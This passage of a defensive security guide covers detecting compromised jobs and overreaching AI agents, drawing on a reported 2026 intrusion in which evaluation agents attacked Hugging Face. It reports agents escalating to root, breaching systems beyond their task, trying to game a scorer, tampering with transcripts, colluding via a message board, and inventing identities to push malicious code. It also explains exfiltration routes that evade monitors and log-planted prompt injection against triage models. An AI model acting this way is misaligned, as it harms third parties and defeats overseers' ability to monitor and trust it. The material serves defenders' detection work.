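A team can find some misuse by comparing the mirror's repositories and accounts with the previous day's list, without examining requests. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later removed the mirror from that environment.

### Choosing rules for outbound connections

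Teams can restrict outbound connections to an allow-list, raise an alert when a job contacts a new destination, or look for unusual traffic patterns, but each method misses different kinds of activity.

| Rule | What it can catch | What it misses | Common false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination allow-list | Contact with any unapproved system | Messages left on approved systems, and requests that approved systems make for the job | A new dependency |
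| First-seen destination | A paste site or rented server that similar jobs never use | Any service that similar jobs already use | A new image, or a service that changes address |
| Volume | Large transfers out of the platform | Short commands and data sent in small pieces | An unusually large dataset |
| Direction | Uploads from a job that should only download | Data hidden in requests to download something | Logs or results that the profile left out |
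| Timing | Requests at fixed intervals | Requests at irregular intervals | Health checks and queue polling |

An allow-list suits conversion jobs because they need to connect to few destinations, and it can block connections as well as report them. A similar restriction worked during the July intrusion. The security company Anzenna reports that one of Hugging Face's databases accepted connections only from approved origins, and that the agents' two attempts to reach it timed out.

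A first-seen rule is useful when the full list is hard to write, such as for training jobs with changing code. It should compare a job with earlier jobs of the same type, since a new pod has no history and every destination would appear new. Domain names work better than IP addresses because cloud services change addresses often.

In July, the agents' channels included paste sites and services that record web requests, according to noze. A dataset worker had probably never contacted either before, so a first-seen rule could have flagged the connections. Elastic has a more specific rule that flags lookups of suspicious file-sharing services. But when direct outbound traffic was blocked, the agents relayed it through a public proxy application on Hugging Face's own platform, and a worker's allow-list would probably have permitted connections to that platform.

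Volume rules work poorly for dataset jobs because legitimate transfers vary so much in size. In one case, the agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. The parts would have averaged about 3 MB each. A platform that converts datasets of up to 5 GB could not set an alert threshold that low without flagging legitimate transfers.

OpenAI now limits research jobs to a small set of approved destinations and checks for attempts to copy data out and for unusual volumes of traffic. The restrictions also cover indirect routes through shared services, which would stay open if only each job's own connections were restricted.

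### When workers polled a public dataset

The control script on Hugging Face's workers would be hard for these rules to detect, because it fetched its commands from a public Hugging Face dataset. At one request every five seconds, each worker would have made 720 requests an hour, or about 13 during a 65-second job.

An allow-list of domains would have permitted every request. A rule that flags first-seen domains or datasets would not have helped much, because the domain was familiar and almost every dataset the workers convert is new to them. If the command file was one kilobyte, an hour of polling would have transferred 720 kilobytes, much less than many ordinary datasets. The direction of traffic would not have distinguished the script from a converter, because both download data and upload results.

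There was also no direct connection to the agents' outside machine for a rule to detect. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says the machine had no direct network path to the company's cluster.

Timing is more informative. A converter reads a dataset and moves on, so hundreds of evenly spaced reads of one file do not look like conversion. Workers may poll their task queue just as regularly, but the team can exclude that service by name. A script could evade a rule based on even spacing by waiting a random time between requests. Counting repeated reads of one file would still expose the script, unless it waited so long between reads that the agents got slow replies to their commands.

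The strongest check is the job profile's rule that a worker may read only the dataset named in its task. Because web traffic is encrypted, flow logs and DNS records show at most that a worker contacted Hugging Face, not which dataset it read. Hugging Face ran both the workers and the website, so it could look up the dataset's name in its own access logs. Another company whose jobs download from Hugging Face would need to send their requests through a proxy that can read them.

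This check will produce some false alerts because a legitimate dataset may refer to files in another repository on the platform. A single read of another repository is therefore weak evidence of anomalous behaviour, but repeated reads of the same repository across several unrelated tasks are much harder to explain.

Limiting the worker's own credential to one dataset would not have stopped the polling, since anyone can read a public dataset without a credential. It might not have stopped the uploads either, because the agents had stolen user credentials with write access. If the script used one of those, Hugging Face's logs would have shown a request from a worker's address under an ordinary user's account. No conversion job should make such a request, so a rule that flags them would raise few false alarms.

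It is also worth grouping requests by dataset. If all 41 workers on which agents ran code had polled one dataset at the same time, it would have received 29,520 requests an hour without any matching jobs in the queue. The agents used more than one dataset, however, so the team should also count how many unrelated repositories each worker contacts. *Dead Drops in Public*, by the security company HiddenLayer (2026), describes four processes on one host using different repositories at once.

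### How read-only access can carry data out

A job can send data out by putting it in the address of a web page it requests. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation of material the agents left in public, reports that the agents at first seemed able only to load web pages, not to submit anything. They worked around this by chaining public services, including a link shortener on which they created almost a million links. Each link held a piece of encoded text and led to the next. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads from these links.

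A rule that classifies requests by direction and treats reading as harmless would have missed this traffic. The team could instead measure the length of the addresses a job requests and count the distinct addresses per site. A converter needs a modest number of predictable addresses, so thousands of long ones that never repeat would stand out.

OpenAI's web cache, which gave some research jobs access to internet pages, also let write requests through. On 26 May, agents used this to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a proxy application there. A cache for jobs that only need to read should refuse requests that upload or change anything, and record each refusal.

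Jobs can also send data out through DNS. When a job looks up a name, a DNS server may pass the request to whoever runs that domain, so the name can contain a message. Swarm traces lists DNS requests among the ways the agents moved data out. The usual sign is requests for many long, unrepeated names under one domain. A DNS server that forwards requests only for approved names blocks this route, provided jobs cannot use another server.

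DNS logs may also be incomplete. According to OpenAI, on 12 July the agents looked up Hugging Face's database servers through a relay that carried the lookups inside web traffic, so an ordinary DNS log would not have recorded them. The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot.

### Why content matching fails on encoded data

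Content matching searches traffic or files for text with a known form, such as the fixed characters at the start of many access keys. It fails if the text no longer has that form. In July, the agents split their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. Splitting can divide a password between two files, and compression and scrambling change its characters.

Anzenna reports that Hugging Face's first automated scan of the captured material found very few secrets, and that the total rose to roughly four times as many once investigators reproduced the agents' encoding. A team that revoked only the credentials from the first scan would have left about three-quarters of the known ones working.

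The first scan probably found less than a quarter of the secrets. Hugging Face says it deciphered most of the payloads, but not all, so the total excludes any secrets in the rest.

Decoding was possible because the investigators had time to work out the method and the key. A scanner that examines traffic as it passes does not have that time. It can try common formats, but Swarm traces found hundreds of encodings, some with several layers. The keys to some encrypted payloads were in separate chains of links.

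Scanning for data that looks random, as encrypted data does, would flag a lot of legitimate traffic on a machine-learning platform, because compressed datasets and many model files look random too. Elastic's rule for processes that encode or split data before using the network has a similar problem, since a converter that compresses and uploads its output does much the same. The rule is more useful for processes outside the converter's normal lineage. Elastic warns that intruders can evade rules based on a sequence of events more easily than rules based on a single outcome.

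Content matching can still detect unencrypted traffic. The agents encrypted stolen secrets but compressed most of their status messages without encrypting them, and these messages contained plain-language labels for commands. HiddenLayer says that most of the infrastructure names in its findings came from those messages. A scanner that decompressed files before searching them could have found the labels, although one later version of the agents' tools also encrypted its status messages.

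## Combining weak signals into an alert

A rule that flags every late metadata query or every unfamiliar destination will produce mostly false alarms. Requiring both signals can remove nearly all of these false alarms, but only if legitimate jobs seldom show both.

### Why one signal is not enough

Suppose a platform runs 20,000 jobs a day and two of them are compromised. One possible signal is a late metadata query, in which a job requests credentials when it has no cloud work to do. Assume that 90% of compromised jobs and 1% of legitimate jobs do this.

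An alert on that signal would catch 1.8 compromised jobs on an average day. It would also flag 1% of the 19,998 legitimate jobs, or about 200. Precision would be just under 1%. At ten minutes per alert, the team would need almost 34 hours to investigate one day's alerts.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. It is easiest to use with odds:

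odds after the signal = odds before the signal × (rate in compromised jobs ÷ rate in legitimate jobs)

Before any signal appears, the odds that a job is compromised are about 1 to 10,000. A late metadata query is 90 times as common in compromised jobs as in legitimate ones. After such a query, the odds are about 90 to 10,000, so the job is still very probably legitimate.

A second signal is a connection to a destination that no similar job has contacted before. If 80% of compromised jobs and 0.5% of legitimate jobs make such a connection, and the two signals are independent, the second signal multiplies the odds of compromise by 160, which makes them 14,400 to 10,000.

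| Alert rule | Compromised jobs flagged per day | Legitimate jobs flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late metadata query | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, if independent | 1.44 | 1 | 59% |
| Both signals, if 20% of legitimate jobs with the first also show the second | 1.44 | 40 | 3.5% |

Requiring both signals removes 199 of the 200 false alarms, but the team now misses 28% of compromised jobs instead of 10%, because some of those jobs show only one signal.

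### When two signals have the same cause

The 59% precision depends on the two signals being independent in legitimate jobs, and they often won't be. For example, a framework update might make a program request fresh credentials and fetch a file from a new address halfway through a job. Every job using the new version would then show both signals, so if 500 jobs switched to it on the same day, the rule could raise 500 false alarms.

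In the last row of the table, the second signal multiplies the odds by only 4, because it appears in 80% of compromised jobs and in 20% of the legitimate jobs that already show the first signal. Precision falls below half once this overlap among legitimate jobs exceeds 0.72%, which is only slightly above the 0.5% expected if the signals were independent.

A team should therefore measure how often legitimate jobs show both signals, rather than multiply the rates of each. On the example platform, a month of records would contain about 6,000 legitimate jobs with a late metadata query, which is enough to estimate the overlap. The month has to include some software releases, because the estimate would be too low without them.

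Two logs can also record the same event. A DNS lookup for an unfamiliar name and a connection to the address it returns are one signal, even though different systems log them.

When many jobs raise the same alert on the same day, the team can check whether they share an image version or a package. If they do, one investigation can cover all of them. The team still has to investigate, because an update to the shared image or package may be malicious.

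The rates for compromised jobs are harder to measure because most teams have few real examples, but errors in these rates affect precision less. If only 45% of compromised jobs made a late metadata query, the precision of the two-signal rule would fall from 59% to 42%. The larger loss would be in detection, because the rule would catch only 36% of compromised jobs.

### Four ways to combine signals

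| Method | How it works | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered-sequence rule | Raises an alert when certain events happen in a set order within a time limit | Events matched to one job, accurate clocks | The intruder waits, skips a step or changes the order; the sensor loses an event |
| Additive risk score | Gives each signal points and raises an alert above a threshold | Points that reflect how informative each signal is | One cause earns points several times; long-running jobs accumulate points |
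| Learned anomaly detector | Learns from past runs and flags runs that do not fit | Clean and representative records, sometimes with labelled attacks | Legitimate software changes; an attack resembles normal work |
| Language-model triage | A language model receives a summary of events and returns a verdict | Enough context to judge, removal of secrets, a model request for each case | Wrong verdicts, refusals, text that an intruder has planted |

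An ordered-sequence rule suits an attack whose steps are already known. For the 86-second breach that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, the rule could look for a package installation, then a credential request, then a connection to a new destination, all in one pod within five minutes. That time limit would be too short for the July intrusion, in which eleven and a half hours passed between the first file read and the first command.

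Every extra step in the sequence is also another chance to miss the attack. If a sensor records each step 90% of the time, it records every step of a four-step attack only 66% of the time.

A risk score does not depend on the order of events. Elastic's rule *Alerts in Different ATT&CK Tactics by Host* (2025) fires when one machine has alerts from different phases of an attack and their combined risk score passes a threshold. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of intruders' methods. Requiring different phases stops one noisy rule from triggering it alone.

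Risk scores are linked to Bayes' rule through logarithms. If each signal's points are the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds of compromise, adding points multiplies the odds. In the example, using base-10 logarithms, a job starts at −4 because its initial odds are 1 to 10,000. The late metadata query adds 1.95 and the new destination adds 2.2, for a total of about 0.15. A total above zero means the job is more likely compromised than not.

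With the 20% overlap, the new destination adds only 0.6 points after a late metadata query, and the total is about −1.4. Always adding the full 2.2 would greatly overstate the danger. A simple remedy is to group signals that have common causes and give full points only to the strongest signal in each group.

Elastic's rule adds up alerts for each machine, which is a poor fit for processing jobs. A node with twenty pods could pass the threshold because of small oddities in twenty unrelated jobs. Keeping a total for each job is better, as is restarting the total when a long-lived worker begins a new task. But an intruder can spread activity over many jobs, as the agents did in July when they ran code on 41 workers. Additional totals for each credential and each destination would help catch that.

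### How accurate learned detectors are

Many learned detectors work from system calls. When several processes run at once, the record mixes their calls together, so neighbouring entries may be unrelated. *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness in the usual approach by regrouping the calls by the file, connection or other object involved. The method then builds a graph of the processes and trains a model to tell attacks from normal activity.

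They tested the method on their own laboratory dataset of 1,309 normal samples and 329 attacks. On average over ten runs, the detector caught 99.23% of the attacks and flagged 0.46% of the normal samples, with a precision of 98.07%. Its F1-score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 98.64%.

With the same error rates as in the laboratory, the detector would have a precision of only 2% on the example platform. Flagging 0.46% of legitimate jobs would produce 92 false alarms a day alongside about two real ones. Precision would be lower because only one job in 10,000 on the platform is an attack, compared with a fifth of the test samples.

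For half of its alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about 0.01% of legitimate jobs. A test with 1,309 normal samples is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.23% (at 95% confidence), or 46 false alarms a day.

The normal samples also cover everyday Linux use, such as system utilities and file management. Dataset conversion could look quite different from this, so a team would have to retrain the detector on its own jobs and measure the false alarms again.

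Other methods in the same comparison flagged between 0.34% and 3.31% of normal samples. The one with the fewest false alarms missed 10.76% of attacks, compared with 0.77% for the new method. When Tao and colleagues removed the part of their model that represents relationships between processes, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.46% to 5.40%, which supports the effort of recording process lineage.

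Results from other tests are harder to translate into daily alerts:

- **Several small clusters.** Zehra and colleagues report 94% precision and 91% of attacks caught for FedMon, using three kinds of staged attack: cryptocurrency mining, copying data out and opening a remote shell. The precision would again be much lower on a platform where attacks are rare.
- **Container detectors.** The survey by Baviskar and colleagues cites one classifier with false-positive rates of 0.02 to 0.12. If those are fractions, as is usual, the example platform would have 400 to 2,400 false alarms a day. The survey also identifies a lack of representative datasets for container attacks.

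The survey's highest figure is an AUC of 99.97% for detecting container breakouts. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen normal run. It does not determine the number of false alarms, which depends on the score threshold the team sets for alerts. Tao and colleagues' figure of 99.80% is also an AUC, not their F1-score.

*Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,252 cases, each with 450 seconds of machine measurements and logs. The cases cover 28 kinds of problem and 16 harmless situations in which the measurements look alarming but the logs explain them. Older detectors and a language model with a simple prompt both did poorly on this test.

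Their own system achieved an F1-score up to nearly 20% higher than those of the methods they compared it with. It first checks the measurements and reads the logs only if something looks wrong. It then applies fixed rules to check whether the measurements and logs both fit the suspected problem. If they do not, it tries other explanations and may give no answer.

This design is promising for processing jobs, where odd behaviour often has an ordinary explanation in another log. But a language model generated the test cases, which a second model and human reviewers checked, so the cases may be easier for language models than real records. Most of the problems in the cases are also faults rather than intrusions.

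### Outcome signals and approved tools

Teams often quieten a noisy rule by exempting an approved program and everything it starts. Like an exemption for a whole service account, this also exempts an intruder who takes over the program. Elastic therefore recommends outcome signals, which are events that matter whichever tool caused them. It lists four that should stay on even when the parent process is an approved AI agent, dataset worker or coding assistant:

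- A worker starts a shell, a download tool or a program that decodes data.
- A process collects credentials from environment variables or files.
- Someone uses those credentials, for example to log in from an unusual place or read secrets.
- A newly created program or an AI-related process contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

The base-rate calculation supports this advice. Suppose that half of all compromised jobs lead to someone using the job's credential from outside the platform, and that this happens with only one legitimate job in 100,000. An alert on that event would catch one compromised job a day and raise a false alarm about every five days. Its precision would be 83%, which is higher than for the two weaker signals combined, and calculating it would not require assuming that the signals are independent.

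Outcome signals such as the use of a stolen credential appear only after the theft has succeeded, so weaker signals are still worth combining for the chance of an earlier warning. The first event on Elastic's list is also of little use for agent evaluations, where shells are routine, so the team has to watch the agent's targets and credentials instead.

Elastic sells the detection rules it recommends, and its post gives no false-alarm rates for them. Elastic also replayed the July intrusion through its own alert-correlation tool, using mock data based on public reports. The replay illustrates how the tool groups alerts but doesn't test how well it would work amid ordinary activity on a real platform.

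### Asking a language model to sort the alerts

Elastic's *Beyond Behaviors* describes triage in which a language model considers a machine's alerts together. A query first selects machines on which at least three different rules have fired. It then summarises the commands, parent processes, files and domains involved. The model must reply in a fixed format with a verdict (attack, false positive or suspicious), a confidence score and a short reason. An analyst receives an alert only if the verdict is attack or suspicious and the confidence is above 0.7.

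The confidence score is the model's own estimate, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such alerts will be real. To find out how often alerts with a given score are real, a team has to compare past verdicts with the results of investigations.

One worked example also shows how an intruder might mislead the model. The model correctly identified a vulnerability scanner, partly because the scanner's name appeared in several file names. Elastic warns the model in its prompt not to assume that activity is harmless because of words such as "test" or "internal", but an intruder can copy a scanner's file names just as easily.

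In June 2026, Elastic tested a similar method on seven days of records from its own cloud machines. The rule looked for uses of wget, a common download tool. Fixed filters removed known destinations, leaving only three for the model to assess. The model classified two as false positives and one as suspicious, which would have produced one low-severity alert.

That is a small workload for an analyst, but nearly all of the reduction came from the filters. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the model is wrong, and none was a known attack, so the test could not measure how many attacks the method would miss.

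A team running processing jobs would need to change those filters. Elastic's example drops the metadata service's address before any data reaches the model, so the model would never receive a hostile credential request. The example also drops any destination that five or more machines have contacted, which removes a lot of routine traffic but could also remove a control server that an intruder uses from dozens of workers.

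Cost limits create another gap. The example sends the model at most 50 combinations of machine and destination per run, with one request for each. If it runs every 15 minutes, as Elastic's *LLM-Based Curl Activity Triage* does, one rule makes up to 4,800 requests a day. If an intruder creates enough unusual traffic to exceed the limit, some combinations will go unexamined. The team should rank the combinations by risk before applying the limit, and raise an alert whenever the limit excludes any.

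Commands often contain passwords and access tokens, so Elastic removes recognizable secrets before sending them to the model. It warns that its patterns do not cover every format and advises keeping the model within the customer's trust boundary.

### Hugging Face's experience, and text planted in logs

Hugging Face says it first detected the July intrusion by using a language model to separate real signals from daily noise and then correlating those signals. It has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes.

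This was a real intrusion on a working platform, which makes it more relevant than a laboratory test. But Hugging Face's disclosure does not say how many false alarms the system normally raises, so we cannot tell from this one success how precise the triage is. The disclosure also does not establish whether a simpler rule on the same records would have found the intrusion.

Hugging Face also used language models to analyse the agents' recovered actions, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried hosted commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose files are public, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

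Those refusals came during the investigation, but a hosted triage model could refuse in the same way, and the most dangerous events would be the most likely to trigger a refusal. Elastic's example query keeps only replies that contain one of the two alerting verdicts, so it would drop a refusal without raising an alert. A team should send refusals and malformed replies to a person.

Language-model triage also gives an intruder a new way to interfere with detection. Logs contain text that the intruder chose, such as file names and web addresses, and a model may treat that text as an instruction. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) reports that planted text can steer a model's analysis of security logs, and that summaries are much more vulnerable than classifications.

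The danger is greater if the model can also act. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that read cloud logs and could run commands to fix problems. The models ran commands planted in the logs in 0% to 86.2% of trials, depending on the model. Instructing them not to carry out fixes reduced the rate to zero for most models, but one still ran planted commands in 30% of trials. Safety filters from three large cloud providers missed most of the planted text inside logs but caught the same text when it appeared alone.

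Elastic sensibly tells its model to treat commands and web addresses as untrusted data, but Shah's evidence suggests that this is not enough. A triage model should have no tools and no permission to change anything. Its verdict can move an alert up the queue but should not be able to close one raised by an outcome signal. The model can dismiss weaker alerts, but an analyst should regularly check a random sample of these against the original records, because the model's summary may repeat what the intruder planted.

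## Telling a fault, an intruder and an overreaching agent apart

An alert can show that a job probably did something wrong without showing whether the cause was a fault, an intruder or an overreaching agent. All three can produce the same log entry. To tell them apart, a responder has to look at what changed before the job ran, what the job was working on and what it did next.

### One metadata query, three explanations

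Suppose a job on AWS requests node-role credentials from the metadata service at 14:05. The job has its own workload identity, so its profile does not permit the request, and no similar job has made one in the past month.

| Evidence | Fault or new dependency | Takeover from outside | Overreaching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent changes | A new image or library, and other jobs that use it make the same query | An unapproved package or a very new release | Nothing relevant |
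| Input file | The query appears whatever the input | The query appears only with this file | The file is an ordinary part of the task |
| Assigned task | Any | Any | An agent's task that needs something the agent cannot reach |
| Does the query serve the task? | Yes, for example when a library looks for storage credentials | No | Usually, but by a route that nobody authorized |
| What followed | Nothing, or access to the job's usual storage | Discovery calls, or use of the credentials from a new address | Attempts to reach whatever the task lacked |

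The scheduler's record is a quick first check. If every job on a new image makes the query and no job on the old image does, the new software is almost certainly the cause, though that software may still be malicious.

The responder can test the input by rerunning the job in an isolated environment, once with the suspect file and once with a harmless one. If the query appears only with the suspect file, that points to a takeover through the input. If the query doesn't reappear, the result is less informative, because hostile code may act only once or only on a production machine.

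A conversion worker hosts no agent, so its own job cannot overreach, but an agent running elsewhere can still take over the worker, as happened to Hugging Face's workers in July. In an agent evaluation, the responder needs to read the task and check whether the agent could have completed it with the access it had.

What happened after the anomaly is often the best evidence of its cause, but an intruder and an overreaching agent can behave alike. An intruder usually explores what the credentials give access to, and an agent that doesn't know where to find a missing file will do the same.

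### When a blocked task explains the action

The OpenAI agent that tried to misuse the package mirror on 8 May 2026 needed files from several Google Drive links for its spreadsheet task but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent reasoned about the problem for a long time, then tried to fetch outside material through the mirror, which was one of the few systems it could reach.

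Someone reading only the mirror's log would have taken this for an intruder probing for a way out. The task record supported a better explanation, because it showed that the agent needed outside files and could not get them. If the addresses in the agent's requests had matched the links in the spreadsheet, the case for an overreaching agent would have been strong. The alert would still have been correct, because the agent had no permission to attack the mirror.

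An agent can overreach for a minor purpose. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test social-media site with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access to the machine, and changed the time. A responder who saw only the privilege change would probably have suspected something much worse.

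Blocked tasks also help predict which agents will overreach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in ExploitGym, the security test behind the July intrusion, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A platform can keep a list of tasks that no run has completed and consider overreach early when one of them raises an alert.

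Checking whether an action serves the agent's task is less reliable when agents cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that put their own tasks at risk to help others. Some volunteered to take down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether the mirror would then supply an easier version built by other agents. Others left scripts that would send back information about the scoring program after the agents themselves had finished.

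Those actions made little sense as attempts to complete the agent's own task. A responder who examined one job at a time might have concluded that an outsider controlled it. The actions make more sense when the jobs are examined together, so the responder should check whether other agents had exchanged messages with this agent.

### What marks an autonomous agent

Repetition is one sign of an autonomous agent. HiddenLayer examined material that the agents had left in two public repositories and found that they often repeated steps that had already succeeded:

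- They wrote code for the same route from cloud credentials to cluster access at least three times.
- They ran one exploit against six copies of a pod within six minutes and got identical output.
- They guessed file names in sequence when a single directory listing would have given them the names.

HiddenLayer suggests several possible causes, including limited memory, test environments that reset, and many copies of a model working in parallel, but it could not tell from the files which was right. METR later found hundreds of agents at work and frequent container resets, which supports at least two of these explanations.

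Ordinary jobs also repeat steps, for example when Kubernetes restarts a failed pod. But a restarted job runs the same program again, whereas the agents rewrote the same step in different code. A responder with copies of the scripts can check for this difference, but one with only connection records may not be able to tell a restarted job from an agent.

The agents' tools also varied in quality. Within one day, the agents produced well-implemented encryption built from standard libraries and an eight-line script for stealing credentials with almost no error handling. HiddenLayer concludes that investigators can no longer judge an attacker's ability from a sample of its tools.

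None of these signs shows whether somebody sent the agent to break in, because they are compatible with both a deliberate attack and an evaluation in which the agent overreached. Sysdig believed that an AI agent chose the later steps of the marimo notebook intrusion of May 2026, which was otherwise a familiar credential theft. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes that case as an attacker's intrusion in which an agent led the work after entry.

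### What the agents' tools could reveal about their aims

HiddenLayer recovered 510 of the 544 objects in the two repositories. The tools could list everything in a cloud account, search stored copies of hard drives and read the start-up logs of virtual machines. HiddenLayer also found an attempt to reach a database, and a change to a container image whose purpose it could not determine. Looking for test answers did not explain all of this, and nothing in the objects distinguished the toolkit from that of an actor with much broader aims.

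The agents' search terms were more informative than the tools' capabilities. One tool searched the whole cluster for the names of the benchmark suite and the group that publishes its grading service. An ordinary thief would have little reason to look for either. Such terms are still weak proof, because an intruder could plant them to mislead investigators.

HiddenLayer says it cannot determine intent from its material. The repositories held only part of one day's activity, and a significant portion of the recovered payloads were encrypted, so the files it could not read may contain clearer evidence of purpose.

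### How the two companies identified the operator

Hugging Face recognized on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion. It thought the system resembled software built for security research, but it did not know which model the system ran on, or whether that model was a commercial service or one anyone could download. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

OpenAI publicly identified its own agents five days later. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual identity-related calls led OpenAI to investigate an ExploitGym run. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account.

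Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It also reported that it had found the outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package mirror during its investigation. These matches connected the two incidents much more firmly than similar behaviour could have.

A victim may therefore have evidence that only the operator can interpret. Sharing hostnames, account names and the identifiers of stolen credentials gives other affected organisations something more specific to search for than a description of the attacker as fast and repetitive.

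### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In the timeline Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions instead of solving it. METR reached a different conclusion after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

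METR found that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand the scoring program. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, which gave them something close to an answer key. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer.

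That belief was false. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags they had calculated. Hugging Face could hardly have inferred from its own logs that the intrusion resulted from a mistake about another company's scoring program.

Some of HiddenLayer's evidence fits METR's account. The agents copied one set of files from Hugging Face that came from an earlier agent's security evaluation and included that agent's session transcript and the verifier's feedback. Those files could help an agent understand scoring, but they would also be useful to an agent looking for solutions.

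METR also found that the agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. They joined anyway because they thought the results would be useful and because they tended to help one another. So although the agents misunderstood the scorer, the intrusion was not simply a misunderstanding of the rules.

The finding on motive is the best available, but METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR warns that its picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable.

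### Ten of 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute

Later that month, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, found overreaching agents in one of its own evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

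Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

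An outside observer could easily have mistaken the agent for a human intruder, because it used false identities and hid its traffic with the Tor anonymity network. Concealment therefore does little to rule out an overreaching agent. AISI's security monitoring caught the agent by flagging its Tor traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. A platform should expect a far lower rate among ordinary processing jobs, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope, though agents overreached in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

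Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent examples. The figures are a reason to check for overreach early in a similar evaluation, but they do not show how often agents in general overreach.

AISI was also uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real people, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may not intend to harm anyone, but its messages still reach real people.

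### What task records and reasoning logs add

A task record lists the assignment, the permitted targets and the tools the agent received. A responder can use it to tell an authorized scan from an unauthorized one without guessing at motives. The platform should store the record where the agent cannot access it.

A reasoning log records the text a model generates while working out what to do. It can reveal a purpose that system calls would not, such as fooling a scorer. OpenAI says its current monitoring of such logs would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in its own review after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

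Agents can also tamper with parts of these records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had replaced a command or its output. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed one word, but the output shown was a different word, which came from a hidden command. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

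The altered passages that METR found were small tests, and the transcripts showed the preparations for them. The agents also did not seem inclined to change the record of their reasoning. A responder should still compare the commands in a transcript with records from a kernel-event sensor outside the agent's control. The victim of an intrusion usually has neither the task record nor the reasoning log and must ask the operator for them.

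### Whether intent should change the response

On one view, defenders should respond to what happened, whoever or whatever did it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new in July but its techniques were not. It recommends short-lived credentials, minimal permissions, and monitoring of the accounts that programs use. Elastic similarly says its existing rules look for the behaviour involved, though it has an interest in selling them.

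OpenAI's experience before the intrusion supports this position. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a job scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents had already gained administrator access to the mirror the day before, and a week later their activity made it unavailable. Staff seem to have considered the activity less urgent because they knew it came from a test than they would have if it had come from an intruder.

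The opposing view is that intent matters because it changes what the organisation has to do next. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. METR also wants to know how training and deployment produced those motives. An organisation can't learn either the motives or their origins by restoring a compromised server, and the same model may behave the same way in its next run.

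The diagnosis affects who needs to know. A fault concerns the software's owner, while an intrusion may concern the police and affected customers. An overreaching agent also concerns the team running the evaluation, the model's developer and anyone the agent contacted. AISI, for example, notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agent had left there.

The diagnosis also affects where responders search. Agents may leave credentials or instructions where later agents can read them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package mirror's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's evaluation, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had created. Cleaning only the job that raised the alert would have left the key material and the accounts in place.

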